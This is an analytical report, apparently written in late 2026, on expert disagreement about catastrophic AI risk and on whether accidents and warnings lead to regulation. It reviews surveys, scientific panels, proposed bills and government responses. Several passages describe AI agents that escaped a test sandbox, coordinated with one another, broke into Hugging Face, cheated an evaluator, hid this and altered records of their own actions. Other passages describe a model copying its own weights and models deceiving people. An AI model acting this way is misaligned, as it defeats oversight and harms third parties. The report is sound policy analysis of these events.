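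Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but the economic costs of limiting it look more like those of climate policy, because a system marketed as able to do almost anything has no close substitute. A limit would be easier to accept if specialised systems could provide most of the benefit, as supporters of a low computation cap hope. Agreement among AI experts that the danger is real would not, by itself, reduce the economic costs of a limit.

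### How far AI experts agree

Surveys of AI researchers are easy to misread. The best-known large one took place in late 2023, before most of today's systems existed. Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 percent of those they contacted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of the survey's questions, on how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.

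A gap that wide between median and mean is a sign of lopsided answers. For example, ten invented answers of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78 percent have exactly this median and mean. "The typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent" and "researchers put it at 16 percent on average" can both describe the same survey, and neither figure is a consensus.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median estimate was 10 percent, twice that of the group asked about the outcome from any cause, even though one cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. The two groups may have happened to differ, but more likely, naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

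Who is asked can matter even more. When the organisers of a Harvard University event asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

More recent surveys have often asked about policy instead. In a survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) reported in April 2025, four in ten said that developers should not build AI as fast as possible, while 29 percent said they should. Those who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely to favour speed, which suggests that not everyone who takes it seriously fears it. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and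 catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Opinion may well have shifted, but the two questions differ, so the figures don't measure by how much. A researcher can also want slower progress because of jobs or copyright without expecting a catastrophe.

The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in 2026 were more worried, but nearly 99 percent had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who think the risks are imaginary rarely choose that career. Only nine worked for a frontier AI company, and of the 211 who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe. The results are good evidence of what risk specialists think, but much weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general think or of opinion in Asia and Africa.

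Experts seem closest to agreement on a narrower worry, the use of AI to automate AI research. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities named it among the most severe and urgent risks. The sample is tiny, but these researchers have direct knowledge of the work.

Some experts have become more alarmed. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Other experts have not become more alarmed, and a few prominent people changing their minds can't show where the whole field stands.

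### Why they disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. The paper also reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

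The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Perhaps people become more worried when they study the arguments, in which case wider education would bring agreement closer. But people who find the arguments silly may also see no reason to learn the vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by explaining the arguments to a random half of a group of sceptics and surveying the whole group again a few months later.

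Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. One expert may expect very capable systems but think they will reliably follow instructions. Another may expect systems that don't follow instructions but think no sensible company would give them access to a power grid. Both would give loss of control a low probability, but for conflicting reasons, so an experiment that changed one expert's mind might not change the other's.

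Narayanan and Kapoor, who also object to using extinction probabilities in policy, offer the most developed alternative to the catastrophic view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An invention changes the world only after people build useful products from it and reorganise their work around them.
2. That takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly.
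3. Society therefore has time to notice problems and respond, as it did with earlier technologies.
4. People can keep control through familiar means such as audits, restricted access and security, without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.
5. Governments should make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. Drastic limits based on speculation would concentrate AI in a few hands and could make society more fragile.

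The history of electricity supports the second step. Factories had electric power for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses the same example but stresses that AI is spreading much faster, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting it run a hospital. AI's recent advances in mathematics don't refute them, because their claim is about how quickly society absorbs an invention, not how quickly the invention improves.

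The argument is weaker against dangers that arise before a system spreads. If a company's own unreleased model escaped its control, the slow pace at which hospitals and factories adopt new technology would offer little protection. The dispute then depends on the fourth step and on whether ordinary security measures would stop a system that was looking for ways around them.

### Joint statements and missing names

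Scientists have also tried to show agreement by signing statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. LeCun did not, because he disagreed with its premise. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell criticised it for focusing on hypothetical dangers and neglecting harm AI companies were already causing.

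In May 2023 many more prominent people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, comparable with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun again did not sign. Company heads and their critics could both sign probably because the sentence acknowledged a danger without estimating its likelihood or proposing specific measures.

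A statement from October 2025 went much further. Its signatories, again including Bengio and Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign. The statement reverses the usual order by having governments impose the ban first and lift it only if scientists agree. Disagreement among experts, usually a reason not to impose a ban, would then be a reason to keep it.

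*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI company employees, including senior executives, signed a petition in July 2026 calling for the government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Someone who thinks the danger unlikely could support this as insurance.

Signed statements show that many well-informed people share a concern, but they can't measure agreement, because nobody counts the people who read a statement and chose not to sign. A missing name is also hard to interpret, since the person may reject the claim, dislike the organisers, fear for their job or never have seen the text.

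### The bodies meant to build agreement

The *International AI Safety Report* is one of two international efforts that governments have backed to establish what scientists know about AI. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, and Bengio chairs it. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the advisers gave only technical feedback.

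The contributors disagree about a good deal. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan, Hinton and Russell were senior advisers. They could work on the same document because it describes their disagreement and doesn't try to settle on a probability.

Bengio and colleagues found early signs, mostly in laboratories, of the abilities a model would need to undermine human control. In one study, a model given the opportunity copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). But models of that period could not reliably complete all the steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks. Bengio and colleagues also found it hard to say when the chance of a model undermining human control would be high enough to justify compulsory safeguards. Their evidence predates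 December 2025.

The UN's effort has a broader membership and had a more contested start. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries.

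In July 2026 the panel warned that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. Shein presents this as a finding that nobody can guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That is accurate, but it is little evidence of how likely such harm is, since nobody can guarantee the safety of most new technologies.

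The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel reported that the agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no person had directed the individual steps. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations.

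The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two possible explanations for an incident involving OpenAI. The more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which fits the view of AI as a normal technology. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel's members refused to treat uncertainty about severe loss of control as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

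The two bodies also define loss of control differently. The UN panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's incident comes much closer to the UN's definition than to theirs, because people did stop the agents. The difference in definitions may therefore explain some of the apparent hardening of opinion between February and September 2026, though the newer evidence also matters.

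The two bodies are also not independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, at least two other UN panel members were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. Their broad agreement is reassuring about the quality of the summary, but it counts for less than agreement between groups that worked separately.

Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* describes the UN panel's ambition as being to AI what the IPCC is to global warming. They work quite differently:

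| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, which nominate scientists to write the reports | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity |
| Approval | Governments approve each major summary line by line | Members reach "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point |
| Pace | A full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports between | A yearly report, with short briefs when something happens |
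| Main limit on its scope | Wide coverage of climate science, impacts and responses | The UN resolution excludes military uses of AI |

The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments soften the language, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. The UN panel could publish a brief within about two months of the Hugging Face incident becoming public, which the IPCC's procedure would hardly allow. But without line-by-line approval, no government has committed itself to the panel's findings, and the country with most of the leading AI companies voted against appointing its members. The panel also excludes military AI, one of the main reasons governments give for racing.

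Guterres has drawn a stronger conclusion than the scientists. At the launch in July, he said "We can no longer say we did not know" and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). His conclusion is a political judgement about how much evidence is enough to act on, and the panel's mandate leaves that judgement to governments.

### Waiting for evidence

The evidence dilemma, whether to act early on weak evidence or wait, is worse for AI than for most technologies because AI changes so fast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *m* months, and a study takes *d* months from its first test to publication, the tasks that the newest models can handle will have grown by a factor of

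$$2^{\,d/m}$$

by the time anyone reads the results. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. A study that takes a year therefore describes systems whose successors can complete tasks three to eight times as long. Climate scientists rarely face this problem, because the atmosphere doesn't change its basic behaviour while they write.

Whether it pays to wait depends on what the evidence will show and whether the rule can be undone. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that some type of AI is dangerous. If it is, it will do $100 billion of damage a year unless a rule prevents it, and the rule costs $10 billion a year. A study will finish after one year. These invented figures give the following average costs over ten years:

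| Policy | If the study settles the question | If the study settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| No rule until the study proves danger | $38 billion | $200 billion |
| One-year rule, then follow the study | $28 billion | $100 billion if renewed every year, $190 billion if it lapses |

Waiting costs $20 billion on average in the first year, plus a one-in-five chance of paying for the rule for the remaining nine years. It costs much less than a permanent rule if the study works, but far more if the study fails and the government keeps waiting. A temporary rule does best in this example, but only if someone has decided in advance what happens if the evidence is still unclear. The calculation assumes that the rule works perfectly, which favors acting early, and that society can recover from the damage, which favors waiting.

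In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn mainly against waiting indefinitely for evidence. They value evidence, but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. A harm that is easy to count will meet the standard sooner than one that is new, diffuse or hidden inside a company. They also note that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did around 1965 and fossil fuel companies did around 1985.

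Those precedents give good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more proof, but they don't show that every such demand is dishonest. By 1965 researchers had compared death rates among large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI. The tobacco comparison therefore works better for harms AI is already causing than for those that experts only predict.

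People who fear premature rules can also cite precedents. In 1986 the US Congress gave weaker privacy protection to emails stored for more than 180 days, because storage was then expensive and people seldom left old messages on a server. Within twenty years many people kept all their correspondence there, but the 180-day limit was still in the statute. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared, which would have been much harder if the law had already passed.

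Early mistakes can also become hard to correct because some people profit from them. Auditors earn fees from a useless test, and large companies may welcome a costly rule that keeps out smaller rivals. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. Experts therefore lack good evidence about the remedies as well as the danger, and a government that acts early may learn little from its mistakes.

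Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They list 15 ways to do this, including model registration, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do substantially more.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors reach a similar position in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policy to follow evidence and to speed up its production. Governments would encourage companies to test models before release and to disclose more about their safety practices. They would also monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Several of the co-authors had worked on the California report that helped lead to SB 53. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus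 on AI policy* (2025) cites both this proposal and Casper's, and argues that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, should build agreement among scientists.

Narayanan is one of Bommasani's co-authors, which suggests that people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still support rules that produce evidence. Such rules cost little and help whichever side turns out to be right. They also offer a rough test of a company's sincerity, because a company that demands better evidence before it accepts any limit should be willing to produce some.

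The weakness of this approach is that governments can collect evidence instead of acting on it. A regulator could receive alarming reports for years without any duty to respond. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, and only 5 percent expected national institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by requiring governments to reassess its limits in light of new science at least every four years, starting in 1990. Governments could accept a modest limit in 1987 knowing they would revisit it, and they soon tightened it. They had instruments that could measure ozone and chlorine in the atmosphere. A similar clause in an AI law would have to specify which tests stand in for those measurements, who runs them, and whether the limit tightens, loosens or stays in place when the results are unclear.

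## Whether accidents and public warnings lead to restrictions

A clause that adjusts limits to new evidence is useful only once a legislature has passed the law containing it, and legislatures have often needed a shock to pass such laws. A warning event is an accident or near miss, short of catastrophe, that shows the public and politicians a danger. Many people who think governments can't yet see the risk from AI expect that a bad enough warning event would change this within months. A serious accident in 2026 was followed by a series of public warnings from people inside AI companies.

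### How a shock opens the way for new law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of sudden lawmaking in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that a legislature makes a major change when three things come together:

- a problem that politicians feel they have to deal with
- a proposal that somebody has already worked out
- political conditions that favour action, such as a new majority or an angry public.

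Kingdon argued that new policy needs a recognized problem, a workable proposal and political support, and usually at least one is missing. A disaster can make a problem obvious overnight and anger the public, which opens what he called a "policy window". The window closes when attention moves on, when politicians feel they have done enough, or when nobody has a workable proposal. If he is right, a law should follow a shock quickly or not at all, and consist mostly of ideas that were around beforehand, so it may not fit the accident well.

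The thalidomide disaster led to the American drug law of 1962. Doctors in many countries had given thalidomide, a sedative, to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, mostly missing or shortened limbs, in an estimated 10,000 children or more. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. The Washington Post reported her refusal in July 1962. Congress passed the law unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October, less than three months after the article.

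Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide scandal got it passed. The final law dropped most of his ideas about prices. It required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, a company could start selling a drug if the agency didn't object within a set period. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness wouldn't have kept it off the market.

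Congress imposed this fully binding restriction without knowing which future drugs would be dangerous. It could put the burden of proof on manufacturers because clinical trials were already an accepted way to meet it. AI developers have no accepted way to meet such a burden.

Chernobyl led to weaker agreements. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted two conventions. One requires a country to tell others about a nuclear accident that may affect them, and the other sets up a system for requesting and giving help. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects before the accident, so negotiators again had something to work from.

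Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, quickly led to two international conventions that created duties to report accidents and provide assistance, but neither limited how anyone built or ran a reactor. Governments didn't adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it has no penalties. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. Some countries did more at home. Italy shut its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987.

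Two famous cases can't show how often shocks lead to laws, because people remember the disasters that changed something. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a Senate proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The shooting had made the problem vivid and a proposal was ready, but the political conditions for passing it were missing.

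### When small accidents come to seem normal

Accidents can also make people less worried. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle, called this process the "normalization of deviance". Hot gas had damaged the seals on several earlier flights. Engineers at first regarded the damage as an anomaly, but they came to accept it as part of flying because each shuttle returned safely. They had seen warning signs for years before the seals failed completely.

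Some of this reassurance is reasonable. Suppose people are unsure whether 1 in 10 escapes by AI agents would end in disaster or only 1 in 1,000, and consider the two equally likely. After ten harmless escapes, the probability that the higher figure is right falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.999^{10}} \approx 26\%$$

The calculation is sound if the next escape resembles the last ten, but not if each escape involves a more capable model, because ten harmless escapes by weak models are poor evidence about a strong one. The total danger can also grow as escapes become more common, even while each one looks less alarming.

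Wiener's point that societies learn from experience depends on their learning the right lesson. After a series of accidents that hurt nobody, voters could conclude that AI accidents are a nuisance, like computer viruses.

### The accident and the warnings of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police.

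Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

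The fullest company account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in late August 2026. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could hack, supposedly without internet access. The agents got online, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. A few refused to take part. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

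OpenAI mostly lost time. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

The weeks before the attack look much like Vaughan's account of the shuttle. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, and the attack followed within days. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response, and calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

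It was a weak warning event because nobody died and there were no victims to photograph. It also takes several paragraphs to explain, whereas a newspaper could show what thalidomide did in one picture.

A researcher's warning seems to have moved the Senate more than the accident did. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report in which people familiar with the Senate's main negotiations said that his resignation was largely what motivated them. This evidence is second-hand, and the timing is hard to interpret because Congress had been away for much of August, so senators may have been reacting to both events when they returned.

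The companies' leaders then took their warnings to the United Nations. On 23 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both asked governments for safeguards. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

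### What legislators proposed

By the end of September, American legislators had at least five significant proposals under discussion, and a British MP had introduced another. They range from a duty to publish safety plans to an outright ban:

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules, and then require approval before release | Not passed |
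| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | Not passed |
| John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (draft) | Require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws | Talks stalled in September, with no law since |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced models, including for loss of control | Not passed |
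| Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Not passed |
| Alex Sobel (UK) | Ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence | Not passed, and opposed by the government |

Kingdon's theory fits the list well in one respect, since Hawley and Blumenthal used the accident to revive a bill they had introduced in 2025. In a letter to congressional leaders obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), they wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI's conduct and sent Altman 16 questions. The Obernolte–Trahan bill resembles the state laws already in force and would impose a duty to report, not a restriction.

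The Senate draft from Thune, the majority leader, mattered most because his party controlled the floor. Stan reports that companies could have challenged a blocked release in federal court, and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said the senators lacked bipartisan agreement, so any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senator John Kennedy had a more modest idea, which was for companies to keep a kill switch under their own control. He thought this was all Congress could do soon, and told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

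Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November election. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that bills were still in committee in December and describes two attempts to prepare for January. Moran and two Democrats are starting a House group on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who also supports a pause, wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946.

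Bills that haven't passed expire with the old Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills will probably have more support in the new Congress, but most will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both houses.

California moved faster than the federal government. LaCasse reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September. Under one, independent organisations will assess frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Their deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029, and neither includes a kill-switch provision.

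#### Whether anyone could recognise a superintelligence in advance

The Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence, is the strictest of the American proposals. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Because the penalties are so severe, developers would need to know whether the ban covers a system before they build it.

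*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, forbids any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also forbids any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

Testers could apply much of the first definition to a finished model by giving people and the model the same tasks, but the result would depend on which people they chose. Some current models arguably qualify already if the comparison is with an average adult. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might count as AGI, according to Axios. The threshold would be much higher if testers compared models with the best expert in each field. Testing a finished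 model would also come too late for a law that bans development, because a company that found it had built a superintelligence would already have broken the law. Companies can forecast a future model's general performance from smaller ones, but they are much worse at predicting particular abilities.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Evaluators could test for some of the skills this would require, such as hacking or evading monitors, but a system that failed a test might still have that skill.

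The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. These characteristics are easier to observe, but taken literally, the ban would cover every system capable of deception, which could remove most leading chatbots from the market. Models have already deceived people in laboratory studies, and OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions in July.

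Nobody could reliably tell in advance that a system met the definition of superintelligence. But under the bill's other main measure, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release, and the new department could reject a model without proving that it was superintelligent. The FDA has worked this way since 1962. A great deal would depend on officials' judgement, however, with no equivalent of a clinical trial to check it.

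#### The British bill

Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, using a procedure that lets an MP outside the government give a short speech proposing a new law. One speech for the bill, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, presented it as a matter of national security and compared a superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". People can grasp that danger more easily than a technical failure because they already know what a hostile power is.

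More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They also asked him to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament had scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but without government support it had little chance of becoming law.

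#### The lawsuit

On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups bypassed legislators and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. The Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. In early December, three weeks after the filing, the case had not stopped development at any of the companies.

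The groups cite the company leaders' own warnings as evidence. This is clever, because a company that has told the Security Council its technology could endanger humanity will find it awkward to tell a judge that the danger is speculative. But judges will want to know what unlawful practice caused the danger and why they, rather than Congress, should halt an industry. The case may also make executives less candid, because their warnings can be used against them in court.

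### Why governments refused

The accident and the warnings got attention, and several politicians already had proposals. Both the White House and the British government nevertheless refused a ban. There are four common explanations for such refusals, and each implies something different about how politicians should behave:

| If politicians refuse because they... | ...they should |
|---|---|
| do not understand the risk | change their minds after a clear explanation or a vivid accident |
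| do not believe in it | reject even cheap precautions against it |
| fear losing to China | refuse to limit their own companies alone, but seek limits that also bind China |
| trust companies or existing powers to manage it | rely on promises and current law, and reconsider when companies say these are not enough |

Words are imperfect evidence, because politicians choose reasons that sound good. It helps to compare what they said with what they did.

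#### Misunderstanding

Sanders told Cappelletti that Trump "has very little understanding of what this issue is about". Trump's remarks at the UN General Assembly in September give this some support. He proposed renaming AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, which suggests he was not using "superintelligence" as researchers do, to mean something nobody has built yet. But Sanders also said that Trump was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown, which is a different explanation from a lack of understanding.

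Misunderstanding does not explain other refusals well. Cruz wrote publicly about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks while his talks were failing. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the company heads were saying in stark terms that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right". His government had refused the superintelligence ban earlier that month. These politicians understood the danger well enough to call it serious, but no restriction followed. They may have missed important technical problems, so the danger may not have been fully legible to them in Wei Dai's sense.

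Inattention may explain the lack of restrictions better than misunderstanding does. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, when alarm about AI was at its height.

#### Disbelief

Trump's statements are most consistent with disbelief in the danger. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said more mildly that the industry's fears of extinction were overstated.

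In the same month, Trump signed the voluntary safety accord with the heads of the AI companies. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security, which sounds much like the first of the Chernobyl conventions. A politician who thought the entire danger imaginary should see no point in such precautions. But a politician could think extinction a fantasy and still worry about hacking, and this narrower disbelief fits the record well. Signing the accord required little of Trump, however, so it doesn't prove much about what he believes.

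Some members of his party did not share this disbelief. The retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis rejected the "hoax" label, and Moran and Hawley backed bills.

#### Competition with China

Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. This is a common objection to a national pause, and people on the other side take it seriously. Amodei says he would accept a global pause that included China and that other countries could verify, but he thinks that unlikely.

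A government that fears losing to a rival should want an agreement that restrains them both. Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was leading China "by a lot".

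Those are the words of someone who expects to win. In models of an AI race, inspections can reassure a country that refuses limits only because it fears being cheated. A country that thinks it is ahead and values first place has much less reason to agree to any limit. The public record so far fits the hope of winning better than the fear of losing, though Trump may have been bluffing before he met President Xi Jinping that week, and refusing UN rules does not rule out a private deal with China.

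China's case offers little evidence on whether accidents and public warnings lead to restrictions. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against rival technology blocs and said every country should be free to choose its own AI. He promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and governments cannot easily recall.

Rivalry explains less about Britain, which has no lead to protect. Its ministers want a single set of global standards and plan to pursue them through the G20. Britain could reasonably think a ban at home would achieve little while other countries carried on.

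#### Trust in companies and existing powers

When company employees and executives asked for rules, Johnson replied that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that they should slow down if they wanted to. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Tillis wanted the industry to design its own rules first, after which Congress could make some of them law.

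The voluntary accord fits this explanation, but the companies themselves said self-regulation would not be enough. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements by 9 September, and company employees had said in their petition that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. If trust in the companies were the main reason for refusing, their own pleas should have had more effect.

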